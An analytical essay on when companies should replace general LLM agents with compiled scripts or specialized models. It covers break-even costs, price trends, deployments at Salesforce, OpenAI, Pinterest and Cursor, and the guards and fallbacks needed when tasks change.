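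The rate of change is also the number owners are least likely to know. Ming and colleagues measured the other costs but had to assume the rate of change. Chundru's cost model for web scripts omits it and treats one model call as enough for any number of reruns, which is right only if the website never changes.

All this assumes that somebody notices when the program fails. Suppose the program makes one more undetected mistake than the agent in every 10,000 runs, and each mistake costs $30 to sort out. The expected loss is $0.003 per run, which is more than the entire saving in model fees. The agent can also make more mistakes than the program, as with the calendar agent that failed on more than half of its entries.

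### Cheaper models and human review

Replacing the agent can still save money when models get cheaper, as long as models also do the building. If all model prices fall tenfold, the agent's runs, the program's few model calls and the compiling all cost a tenth as much. The break-even count therefore stays at 50, although less money is at stake.

If an engineer also has to spend an hour reading and testing the program, at a cost of $60, the building cost rises from 11 cents to $60.11, and the break-even count rises from 50 runs to about 27,000. Cheaper models make replacement harder to justify when people do part of this work. If model prices fall tenfold, the engineer still costs $60 but each run saves only a tenth as much, so the break-even count rises to about 270,000.

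If every change to the task needs another hour of review, the task also has to stay the same for at least 27,000 runs on average, which is more than two years at a thousand runs a month.

Human review is a realistic assumption for work that matters. The Microsoft system in *Progressive Crystallization* removes the last model calls from a workflow only after at least 50 successful runs and after a person has reviewed the final logic. García-Carrasco, Ming and their colleagues count only model fees when they calculate how many runs it takes to break even, so an owner who also pays reviewers will need more runs than they report.

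Savings soon cover an hour of review, though, if the agent is expensive or runs very often. If each agent run costs $5, replacing the agent recovers the $60 after 12 runs. Trooskens and colleagues estimate that a million function-calling requests a month would cost $22,000 with direct calls to a large model and $555 with compiled programs, including $500 for servers. The difference would pay for more than 350 hours of review every month. So the figure of 27,000 applies to tasks like the artist one, where the agent already costs only a fifth of a cent.

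More tasks are moving into that cheap range. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined test results with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. The paper attributes a factor of about 3 to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. The programming estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 21 price points.

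Prices per token have fallen more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. The gap is presumably mainly because new cheap models can often do what only expensive ones could do before, which a price per tier doesn't capture. Prices can also drop suddenly, as when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens in the summer of 2026 (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*).

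Over the same period as their price data, however, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. A stable task doesn't get harder, so its owner can move it to a cheaper model every year, but an owner who keeps giving the agent more ambitious jobs will pay more.

For the stable task, then, waiting is an alternative to replacement. Suppose the task runs $n$ times a year and the agent's price falls by a factor $g$ each year. All future spending on the agent adds up to

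$$na\left(1+\frac1g+\frac1{g^2}+\dots\right)=na\,\frac{g}{g-1}$$

With $g=5$, this is only 1.25 times the first year's spending. A program that needs an hour of review must therefore recover most of its cost in the first year, which takes about 21,600 runs. At the slower decline Du measured for economy models, about 12,600 runs in the first year would be enough if the task then continued for several more years.

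This calculation somewhat underestimates the cost of keeping the agent, because the owner has to spend time testing each new model on the task and the decline may not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that models below some size may never have general agentic abilities. It adds that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than their real abilities warrant, so a cheaper model that matches last year's model on benchmarks may still be a worse agent.

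It is also uncertain whether the reviewer will remain human. If owners come to trust a model to check the program, the cost of review will fall along with the other costs, and the break-even count will drop back towards 50.

### Many runs, few task types

To see what these thresholds mean for a whole company, take an invented example. A company makes a million agent runs, spread over 10,000 types of task. The most common type occurs twice as often as the second, three times as often as the third, and so on. Words in a long text follow roughly this pattern, but for agent tasks it is only an assumption. The type with rank $k$ then occurs

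$$n_k=\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{k\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{10{,}000}\right)}\approx\frac{102{,}170}{k}$$

times. The most common type comes up about 102,000 times and the rarest about ten times. If every type has the costs of the artist task, the company should replace the agent on all types that occur at least as often as the break-even count.

| Human review per program | Break-even count | Task types replaced | Share of types | Share of runs |
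|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 2,043 | 20% | 84% |
| $6 | 2,750 | 37 | 0.4% | 43% |
| $60 | 27,000 | 3 | 0.03% | 19% |

If the programs need no review, they take over most runs, but the general agent still handles most types of work. As in the office with a thousand invoices, this is because the common types account for so much of the total. If each program needs an hour of review, replacing the agent is worthwhile for only three types, and the agent still handles most runs.

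Spending falls by less than the share of runs handled by programs suggests. The million runs would cost $2,247 with the agent alone. With 2,043 unreviewed programs, the total is about $609, or 73% less. This consists of $365 for the agent to handle the remaining runs, $225 to build the programs, and $19 to run them, so nearly all of the remaining spending goes to general models. With an hour of review per program, the total rises to about $2,011, which is 11% less than using the agent alone.

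The result depends on how uneven the frequencies are. If all 10,000 types occurred 100 times each, the company should replace the agent for all of them when there is no review, and for none of them when there is.

Whether replacing the agent saves money also depends on how long the task types last. If the same 10,000 types stayed unchanged over ten million of the company's runs, even the rarest would come up about 100 times and be worth writing an unreviewed program for. That would support the narrow camp's prediction, unless new rare types kept appearing.

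### Deciding without knowing the future

In the example, the company knows how often each task will return. Usually a company has to guess, and it may build a program for a task that never comes back or spend years paying the agent for work a program could do for less.

Computer scientists study this choice as the *ski rental problem*. A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for a fixed price, without knowing how many days of skiing are left. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) uses the standard measure of a rule for when to buy, the competitive ratio, which is the worst-case ratio of what the rule costs to what someone who knew the number of days would have paid.

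A good rule is to keep using the agent until the total spent on it equals $C$, the cost of building the fixed policy, and then build the policy. If the policy's running cost is negligible, the owner never pays more than about twice the lowest possible cost. If the task stops before the switch, the owner has paid only for the agent, which was the best choice. If the task continues, the owner has paid $C$ for the agent and $C$ to build the policy, while somebody with perfect foresight would have built it at once for $C$.

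No other fixed switching point gives a better guarantee. If the owner builds after spending some amount $x$ on the agent and the task then stops, the total cost is $x+C$. The best choice would have cost $x$ if $x$ is less than $C$, or $C$ if $x$ is more than $C$. In both cases, the owner has paid more than double the cost of the best choice. For the artist task, the rule means switching after about 49 agent runs.

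A forecast can improve on this. An accounts department can be fairly sure that invoices will keep coming, so it has little reason to wait before replacing the agent. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (2025) analyzes rules that set the length of the wait by the predicted probability that the skiing will outlast the break-even point. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* uses a forecast of the whole range of possible durations. It also limits how far the rule can follow the forecast, because following a confident but wrong forecast could cost far more than twice the optimum.

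Ming and colleagues built a rule of this kind for agents, called PACE. It compiles a task only if the expected savings exceed the expected building cost, including failed attempts. It also never lets total spending exceed 1.25 times what the agent alone would have cost by then. With a single task, the extra 25% has to cover the whole first attempt, so spending on the agent must reach four times the building cost before PACE can compile anything. For the artist task, that would take about 196 runs.

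The simulations used to test PACE took the order and frequency of tasks from four real logs, including hospital records of sepsis cases and edits to Wikipedia, and took costs from the researchers' own trials. On average, PACE cost 17.3% less than always using the agent, though in 3 of the 12 tests it cost up to 3% more. In all 12 tests, a simpler rule that tried to compile every task as soon as it had three traces did worse than never compiling.

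A saving of 17% is far smaller than the 98-fold saving per run of the AppWorld programs, because most tasks in a real stream of work are too rare, too changeable or too hard to compile, at least under the conditions that Ming and colleagues assumed. Even frequent tasks don't always save money when compiled. When they assigned the most expensive and failure-prone builds to the most frequent tasks, PACE cost 1.5% more than the agent.

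### The upkeep of stored shortcuts

Every program an owner keeps can also make other tasks more expensive, because something has to work out which program, if any, fits a new request. Researchers encountered this problem in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a general planning program that, like Soar, learned rules from its own problem-solving. A rule might be to reject a certain kind of move. But PRODIGY had to check which of its rules applied at each decision, which took time.

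Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, gave the condition for a useful rule. The total benefit of applying it must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. If a rule applies to a share $p$ of decisions, saves $s$ steps when it does, and takes $m$ steps to check every time, it is worth keeping only if

$$ps>m$$

Learning a correct rule can make a system slower. If a rule saves 100 steps but applies to only one decision in 50, it saves an average of two steps per decision. If checking whether it applies takes three steps, the rule adds more work than it saves. Researchers came to call this the *utility problem*.

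PRODIGY therefore measured how much time its rules took and saved as it worked, and discarded those that took more than they saved. *Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), a review of Minton's book on the system, reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about a fifth of the rules. With those, it solved problems two to three times faster in three simple domains, including stacking blocks and scheduling jobs. The measurements were imperfect because useless rules could be credited with some of the savings that good rules had produced.

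The problem has returned with agents that choose from a library of stored skills. Suppose the company in the example gave its agent a 50-token description of each of its 2,043 programs. The agent would have to read about 100,000 tokens before doing anything, more than the roughly 90,000 that an entire agent run took on the AppWorld tasks. PACE counts this reading against each listed program and takes programs off the list when they have been idle for a while, but keeps them in storage in case the task returns.

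A long list of skills also leads to mistakes. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a model picked the right skill 96% to 98% of the time from a library of 16 to 32 skills. Its accuracy fell to 78% with 128 skills and to 64% with 256. *Skill-Use* (2026) found a drop between one skill and ten and little change after that, but its largest library had only 30 skills, a size at which the other experiment also showed hardly any decline.

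When agents fail in a large skill library, they often open no skills. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) attributes this partly to agents having to choose skills while also solving the task. When the same models only had to choose, they still found 73.9% of the relevant skills in the full library. Sorting skills into groups and choosing a group first also helps, according to *Dynamic Agent Skills*.

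An owner can avoid most of this upkeep when something outside the model identifies the task. If every invoice arrives in one mailbox, ordinary code can start the invoice script, and the script adds nothing to the cost of other work. This is harder when requests arrive as free text from many people, because the model may have to read about each script to choose one, and it can get confused. For a task that comes up once a year, that can easily cost more than the script saves.

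### Routine work below, exceptions above

Firms separated cheap routine work from expensive work that needs judgment long before computers. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains this division with a model in which teaching every worker to solve every problem is wasteful, and finding out in advance who can solve a particular problem is costly. Production workers therefore learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists, who deal only with exceptions.

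Suppose each of the firm's workers meets one problem a day and can solve 80% of these problems, and a specialist needs a tenth of a day to solve each of the others. One specialist can then support 50 workers. If the workers learn enough to solve 90%, the same specialist can support 100. The firm should keep training its workers until another lesson costs more than answering the questions it would prevent.

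A company that uses scripts and a general agent is structured much like a firm with workers and specialists, provided that the scripts can detect cases they can't handle. Building a script corresponds to training a worker, and running the agent corresponds to asking a specialist. One difference is that a specialist has limited time, whereas a company can run as many copies of an agent as it is willing to pay for. Price, rather than time, therefore limits how much the company uses the agent.

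When asking for help becomes cheaper but training doesn't, workers should learn less and ask more. The break-even formula implies the same for agents. As long as people have to review the scripts, falling model prices move routine work from scripts to the general agent, starting with tasks that were barely common enough to justify a script. If models also do the reviewing, building scripts becomes cheaper along with asking the agent, and the scripts keep that work.

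## What companies have deployed

Companies seldom publish how their agents work, so the best way to learn which parts are fixed is to ask their engineers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) reports interviews with the teams behind 20 agents with real users, 14 in full production and six in pilots, and a survey of 306 people who build agents. The interviews and survey took place between April and November 2025. The paper bases its main results on the 86 survey respondents whose systems were in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so many of the figures rest on fewer than 86 answers.

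### Fixed steps, general models

Of the 20 agents, 16 follow a structured workflow. One of them, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each step but can't change the order. In the survey, 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five (60 people answered this question). The teams said they had limited their agents' freedom to make them more reliable.

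Most of the models in these workflows are general. Fourteen of the 20 teams use them as supplied, without further training, and 17 of the 20 use closed models, whose weights only the supplier has. Most of these agents therefore follow a fixed order of steps but use a general model to carry out each step.

The teams avoided training because it takes a lot of work, which they would have to repeat whenever they moved to a newer model. Two teams said the general models already met their needs. But prompts can also break when a model is upgraded, so one team keeps old models running beside new ones.

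The teams also considered the cost of running a large model negligible compared with the cost of the experts whose time it saves, such as doctors and senior engineers. This explains why they don't mind paying for an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent is cheaper than a script for the same job. Teams that compare an agent's cost only with an expert's may never compare it with a script's.

Teams that trained a model often faced a time limit or a very large volume of work. Four of the 20 agents had to respond within a fixed time, and three of those used trained models. Another team trained an open model for infrastructure maintenance because a supplier's model would have been too expensive at that volume and the company already owned the hardware. This was also the only team that let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict automatic tests. Unusually, then, the agent with the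 fewest fixed steps used a model trained for its job.

Pan and colleagues don't present their figures as estimates of how common each practice is. They found their first interviewees through their professional network, most of the teams were in the Americas, and some companies couldn't take part because of their own policies. Even if the 20 agents were a random sample, a result of 16 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share between 56% and 94%.

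The survey sampled people who build agents, so it probably missed companies that had already replaced their agent with a script. This bias is a more serious limit for the question of replacement, and it also affects the finding that 83% of those who had evaluated alternatives preferred the agent to other software or to people.

Vendor surveys from the end of 2025 partly agree. *State of Agent Engineering*, from LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, received 1,340 responses, nearly two thirds of them from the technology industry. It found that 57% of organizations did not fine-tune models, while a third had invested in running their own. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), based on a survey of more than 500 technical leaders, reports a shift from simple tasks to complex workflows that span several teams. This shift fits the view that general agents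 will remain in use, although long workflows can also have fixed steps.

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined 6,003 public workflows from n8n, a tool in which users connect apps and models in a diagram. Only a small fraction required a person's explicit approval at any point. Many of these workflows may never have run in a business, but the finding suggests that the frequent human checks in the interviewed companies don't come automatically with fixed steps.

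### Salesforce moves decisions into code

Salesforce sells customer-management software, and its Agentforce product lets businesses build agents that talk to customers and act on their accounts. The redesign of Agentforce is the clearest public case of a company taking decisions away from a model after businesses had tried letting the model make them.

In the original version of Agentforce, a model chose every step. According to Salesforce, even a simple conversation needed at least three model calls, to select the topic, select an action and write the reply. Two identical requests could take different routes, so customers could not test a process properly or show an auditor that the agent always followed it. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, Mui describes another common failure, in which an agent helping someone fill in a home builder's inquiry form loses track of the form when the person asks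 about the weather in Austin.

The new version has been generally available since February 2026. Users write a script that mixes program logic with instructions for a model. A compiler turns the script into a graph of steps, and the software that runs the graph calls a model only for those instructions. Code handles arithmetic, data fetching, validation, conditions and the transitions between steps.

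Salesforce lists eight points at which the system still calls a model. The most important are working out what the user wants when this isn't obvious, choosing the next action where the script leaves it open, and writing the reply. A model also checks whether the reply agrees with the retrieved data. Salesforce tells its customers to write decisions as code wherever code can express them, and to keep the model for judgement, interpretation and language.

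Salesforce's example is a bank transfer. Code checks that the customer has named both accounts and a positive amount, then compares the amount with the transfer limit. Until those checks pass, the transfer function is missing from the list of tools the model receives, so no wording of the request can make the model transfer the money early. If the amount is over the limit, the model explains the options, such as sending the maximum instead. Salesforce adds that the model must never set the variable that unlocks the transfer, because the safeguard would then depend on the model's judgement again.

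People disagreed about what the redesign meant. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Morgan recounts a report in The Information that quoted Sanjana Parulekar, a senior vice president at Salesforce, as saying the company had "more trust in the LLM a year ago". Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, replied that the company wanted more control but had not lost trust, and that it had said from the start that a model alone is not enough. He disputed the tone of Parulekar's remark more than its substance, since he also said that models reason less consistently as processes get more complex, and that 90% consistency is unacceptable in finance or health care.

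The worry about long processes is reasonable because small error rates compound. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a ten-step process without error about 90% of the time and a twenty-step process about 82% of the time. Fixing the order of steps in code prevents errors in choosing the next step, but not errors within a step. Thattai gave Morgan no figures on how much the redesign had reduced errors or costs.

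Salesforce doesn't want to return entirely to fixed rules. Mui, who leads Agentforce engineering, recalls that older decision trees needed rewriting whenever a company added a product line. A general model therefore still handles the conversation.

### OpenAI stops training customers' models

OpenAI began letting developers fine-tune GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*, thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. Two years later the company decided to close the service.

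OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the schedule for phasing out fine-tuning. On May 7, 2026, the company stopped accepting organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. From July 2, it also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the general models they are based on.

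OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with all their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, so many customers will lose their fine-tuned models just eight days after the last training jobs. A company that rents a model can keep its weights fixed only as long as the supplier keeps running them. The interviewed companies that avoided training because of upgrades therefore had a reasonable concern.

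The official notice gives no reason for the closure, but *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email to developers that does. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it saw "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

This is plausible, but customers could not compare prompting and fine-tuning on the same new model. According to an April 2026 forum reply copied in *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), OpenAI's documentation did not list any GPT-5 model as available for fine-tuning. Anyone who wanted a fine-tuned model had to start from an older one, which would reduce demand even if fine-tuning were still useful.

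Cost remains a reason to fine-tune models even as they get better at following instructions. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Model optimization* still recommended fine-tuning a smaller, cheaper and faster model for a particular task when a larger one isn't cost-effective. NVIDIA's researchers also give cost as their main reason for using small models.

*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) offers two interpretations of the closure. The largest models may have become good enough at most things that customers don't need to adjust them. Or the big laboratories may now specialize the models themselves, by training them for a handful of uses and for the laboratories' own surrounding software, which would mean that suppliers rather than customers choose the specialization.

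OpenAI's decision concerns only its service for its own models, so it doesn't settle whether specialized models are worthwhile. Sawers notes that customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Google and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, and anyone can train an open model. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI, said that a few companies, such as Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model.

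OpenAI has also withdrawn Agent Builder, the part of its AgentKit in which users drew workflows with fixed steps. It was due to close on November 30, 2026. Mui had cited AgentKit as evidence that the industry was converging on structured workflows. OpenAI directs users to a programming kit, in which they can still fix the steps, or to agents in ChatGPT, so neither closure is good evidence about the method behind the product.

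### Models trained for one job

Companies' own engineering papers show specialized models doing well in services, such as search, that have to make the same quick judgement an enormous number of times. *Improving Pinterest Search Relevance Using Large Language Models* (Wang, Sundararaman and colleagues, 2024) describes one example. A large model is too slow to judge how well many images match a query while the user waits. Pinterest's engineers therefore trained a large model on people's ratings of search results, used it to rate many more results, and trained a small model on those ratings. In a live test, the new system improved a standard measure of relevance by 2.18%.

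This is distillation much as NVIDIA's researchers recommend it, but the small model did not replace a general agent. It improved on an earlier ranking system that was also narrow. The large model helped train the small one but did not serve users directly, like Waymo's large teacher models.

*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to avoid running a large model on everything. Google's system first filters the advertisements and groups similar ones. A large model then reviews one advertisement per group, and software applies its decision to the rest. This cut the number of reviews by a factor of more than 1,000 and found twice the share of violations that an older, non-language model did. The method resembles Michie's memo functions from 1968, but it also reuses stored answers for cases that are only similar, so a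 mistake about one advertisement spreads to its whole group.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has one of the busiest specialized models. The model suggests a programmer's next edit and handled more than 400 million requests a day when the company published *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). A general agent was never a realistic option for this work, because at the price and speed of the agent run on the artist task, it would cost about $900,000 a day and take most of a minute to make each suggestion.

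Cursor keeps retraining its editing model, even though the model does only one job. It releases new versions throughout the day, trained on which suggestions users accept. One version made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and users accepted them 28% more often. The best way of doing the job is apparently still changing even though the job itself has stabilized, and a company needs its own training staff and a constant supply of feedback to keep up.

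Reports of savings in ordinary office work are weaker. Asplund (2024), in *Kyle Corbitt, CEO of OpenPipe, on the future of fine-tuning LLMs*, reports that Ramp, Notion and Databricks cut some of their costs by 90% by training small open models on the outputs of models such as GPT-4. The figure comes from an interview with the head of a company that sells this kind of training. Model prices have also fallen a lot since 2024. At the lower rate Gundlach and colleagues measured, a factor of five per year, the price of a general model of constant ability falls by 90% in about 17 months. Small models get cheaper too, but a company that trained one in 2024 and never revisited the decision may now be saving much less than it thinks.

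Custom models trained to outperform general ones have lasted less well. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) describes how Cosine, which makes coding agents, scored a record 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, with a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Within a year, publicly available general models scored above 70%. Harvey, a legal AI company, worked with OpenAI to train a custom model on case law because general models didn't know enough of it. In May 2025, Harvey reported that seven ready-made models outperformed its original system on its own legal benchmark, and it added models from Anthropic and Google to its product.

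Cosine and Harvey were doing broad, difficult work, and each new general model did it better than the last. Pinterest and Cursor needed speed at such high volume that even a cheap general model would be too slow or too expensive. Improvements in general models haven't removed that need.

### The reaction against token spending

In LangChain's late 2025 survey, respondents named cost as a problem less often than in earlier years. In spring 2026, technology companies encouraged "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, and some ranked their staff by how many they used. By that summer, many companies were trying to cut their AI bills.

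*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use and that Amazon had scrapped its ranking. Uber's cap was $1,500 a month per employee, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). Landymore also cites a finding by the payments company Ramp that the heaviest business users spent about $7,500 per employee per month.

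The argument that model costs are negligible beside expert labour fails at $7,500 a month, which is nearly four fifths of what an engineer earns at $60 an hour (about $9,600 a month). It still holds for a more ordinary user. ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) quotes Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, who gave the example of $200 a month per developer, about 2% of the same pay. But Wang advises companies with as many as 20,000 developers, which at that rate would spend $4 million a month, and said their token costs had been doubling almost every other month.

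Companies in these reports mostly responded to high bills with caps, cheaper models and "model routing", in which software sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. They did so even though high bills should make fixed policies more attractive, since each run a fixed policy replaces saves more money. Wang complained that companies used Claude Opus, a large and expensive model, even to write emails. Sending those emails to a smaller general model cuts the bill but doesn't replace a general model with a narrow fixed policy.

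Companies probably chose caps and cheaper models over compilers because of the kind of work they were paying for. Much of the spending that alarmed them was on coding agents, and coding assistants were by far the agents that LangChain's respondents most often reported using every day. Programmers rarely ask for the same change twice, so there may be little for a script to take over. A cap or a cheaper model works immediately on every kind of request, whereas a compiler needs a task that repeats.

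### Which parts companies have fixed

The deployments described here differ in what their owners have fixed.

| Deployment | Order of steps | Weights | Whole behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agents studied by Pan and colleagues | Fixed | General | Open within each step |
| Bank transfer in Agentforce | Fixed for the checks and the transfer | General | Fixed for the checks, open in conversation |
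| Infrastructure agent studied by Pan and colleagues | Open | Trained for the job | Open |
| Search ranking at Pinterest | One judgement, no steps to plan | Trained for the job | Fixed until the next version |
| Edit suggestions at Cursor | One judgement, no steps to plan | Trained for the job | Fixed for hours |

Companies have mostly fixed the order of steps, in business processes that already had rules before they used agents, such as insurance approvals and bank transfers. They have trained model weights for single judgements that recur at very high volume or under a time limit. Where code can calculate or check something, such as whether an amount exceeds a limit, they have fixed the behavior completely. They still use general agents for coding and research, where every request is different.

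Few of these cases involve a fixed policy taking over a task that an agent had learned. The insurance agent follows a process that people had already used, and at Pinterest a narrow model replaced another narrow model. Agentforce comes closest, because its customers started with a model that chose every step and now use code for many of those choices. Salesforce attributes the change mainly to reliability and audits, but also cites the cost of model calls. If its customers are typical, the price of a run may be a poor guide to when companies replace an agent, and companies may move a process that must run the same way every time into code long before it reaches its break-even count.

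## What happens when the task changes

A company that moves a process into code assumes that the process will stay roughly the same. If the process changes, the program may stop, which causes a short delay. It may also do the wrong thing and still report success, which can cause far more harm because nobody knows to look for the error.

### Changes in the surface, the mix and the goal

The invoice script's task can change in several ways. A supplier may move the order number, or an update to the accounting program may rename a field, but these changes affect only the surface of the task and the job stays the same. The mix of cases can also shift, so that familiar kinds of invoice arrive in new proportions. The goal can change too, for instance when the head of finance decides that bills over $5,000 need a second signature. *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues, 2026) makes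 a similar distinction in software testing between structural changes, which rearrange a page, and logical changes, which alter what the application does.

A guard can often detect a surface change because something the script expects is missing, but sometimes the script finds something else in its place. Kluge and Stocco (2025), in *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications*, give an example from Zoom's home page. In September 2022, the second item in the top bar was a link that dialed a phone number. Four months later, it was "Support". A script that finds the link by its position would click on "Support" without raising an error.

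A change in the mix of cases can't be detected from any single case. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank whose software sorts customer messages and passes a message to a person when it is less than 90% confident. Normally one message in ten is a complaint, but after a service outage it is four in ten. Suppose the software sorts 80% of complaints correctly and 95% of everything else. Its accuracy then falls from 93.5% to 89%, although no individual message looks unusual. A running count of complaints would reveal the shift quickly, because the bank should normally expect about 10 in every 100 messages, give or take 3, and 40 is far outside that range.

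Checks on the invoice or the screen can't detect a change of goal, because the invoice and the screen look the same as before. The script pays a $6,000 bill as it did last month, even if it shouldn't under a new rule. A general agent would also pay it if nobody had told it about the rule, but telling it takes one sentence. To update the script, somebody has to remember that it exists, find the right line and test the new version.

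### Fast code with a way back

Programming languages have had well-developed guards and fallbacks for decades. In JavaScript, the expression `a + b` adds two numbers but joins two pieces of text, so general code has to check the types of `a` and `b` every time. A just-in-time compiler monitors the program as it runs. If `a` and `b` have been whole numbers a thousand times in a row, the compiler generates fast code that only adds whole numbers, with a quick test in front. If the test fails, the program returns to the slow general code.

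Switching from fast code back to general code is difficult because the program is partway through running. Hölzle, Chambers and Ungar solved this for the Self language in *Debugging Optimized Code with Dynamic Deoptimization* (1992). Their compiler sped up programs by merging small procedures into the code that used them, but this made the running program hard to inspect. If a programmer changed one of those procedures while the program was running, the merged copies became out of date. For certain points in the fast code, the compiler recorded how to reconstruct the state that the general code would have had. The system could then discard the fast code and continue from the same place in the general code.

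An office can copy this design only in part. The compiler can list and guard every assumption because it makes them all itself, but nobody has such a list for an invoice script. The slow code is also correct by definition, since it is what the programmer wrote, whereas an agent that takes over from a script can make its own mistakes. And a compiler can reconstruct the state of a calculation, but if a script fails between entering a bill and scheduling its payment, the agent has to find out which step is already done.

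It therefore helps to catch problems before a run starts. In the workflows that García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled, the software first checks that every function the program needs is available, so a missing function can't stop the program halfway.

### PreAct's checks and failures

*PreAct*, a system by Bojie Li of Pine AI, applies guards and fallback to tasks on a screen. When an agent succeeds at a task, a model turns the run into a small program of states and actions. Each state has a check on the screen, and each action has placeholders for values such as a name. For example, the program for adding a phone contact starts by checking that the "create contact" button is visible, tapping it, and checking that the form is open. If a check fails, the agent takes over from the current screen and finishes the task. The system can then compile that run into a new program.

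Screen checks alone were too weak. One contact program filled in the form, pressed Save and passed all its checks, but no contact existed afterwards. The published version shows how this can happen. After typing the first name, the program checks only that the last-name field is visible, not that the first name is there, and its final state includes no screen check.

*PreAct* therefore tests each new program before storing it. It resets the apps, runs the program from the start and has the benchmark's evaluator check the result. Li had agents do three sets of tasks twice with this test and twice without it. The table gives the average change in the number of tasks solved from the first pass to the second.

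| Tasks | Number of tasks | With the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | 15 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Desktop programs | 6 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| Questions about a web shop's records | 12 | −4.0 | −5.75 |

Without the test, the agent got worse with practice, because it kept reusing programs that ran smoothly and did nothing useful.

Replays ran 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent, but Li measured this on the web-shop tasks, where the test rejected about 83% of the programs, so most tasks had no program to replay. At first the system had no fallback for those tasks, and it solved only 2 of the 12 tasks on the second pass. When Li had it run the agent again instead, it solved 6.25 on average. Muscle-Mem, a tool that replays recorded actions without checking the screen and calls the agent when a replay fails, did equally well, so a fallback mattered more on these tasks than good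 guards.

The experiments barely test how well the screen checks handle real changes, because the apps hardly changed between passes. Removing the checks lowered the score by about two thirds of a task out of 15, which could be chance. A harder trial used programs compiled from six desktop tasks on 30 other tasks. The agent solved 56% with these programs, compared with about 67% in a single pass without them. It sometimes picked a program compiled from a task that only sounded similar, and wasted steps before falling back.

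The test before storage also has a serious practical limit, which the paper acknowledges, because it performs the task a second time. This is harmless in a simulator, but in an accounts department it would mean paying a supplier twice. To avoid this, the owner would need a test copy of the accounting system or a check that only reads the result.

### How reliable a fixed policy has to be

Whether to use the fixed policy for a particular run depends on the cost of being wrong. Let $a$ be the agent's cost per run and $r$ the fixed policy's, as before. Let $q$ be the probability that the fixed policy gets this case right, and $L$ the cost of a wrong action. If the agent is always right, the fixed policy is cheaper on average when

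$$r+(1-q)L<a$$

which means

$$q>1-\frac{a-r}{L}$$

For the artist program, the saving $a-r$ is about $0.0022. If a wrong action costs $1, the program must have a probability of more than 99.8% of being right to save money overall.

Agents make mistakes too. If the agent is wrong with probability $e$, its expected cost is $a+eL$, and the condition becomes

$$q>1-e-\frac{a-r}{L}$$

So the fixed policy doesn't have to be nearly perfect. It only has to be nearly as reliable as the agent.

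| Cost of a wrong action | Required reliability if the agent is never wrong | If the agent is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 77.8% | 76.8% |
| $1 | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| $30 | 99.99% | 98.99% |

A wrong song in a playlist might cost a cent, so almost any working script is worth using. For a payment, the saving in model fees is too small to matter, so the owner should use whichever makes fewer mistakes, the script or the agent.

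An owner would need about 1,360 runs in a row without an error to be 95% confident that a program meets a standard like 99.8% accuracy, and those runs count as evidence only while the task stays the same. The program also has to meet that standard on the case at hand, and a script that is right 99.9% of the time overall may be almost certain to fail on the first invoice with a new layout.

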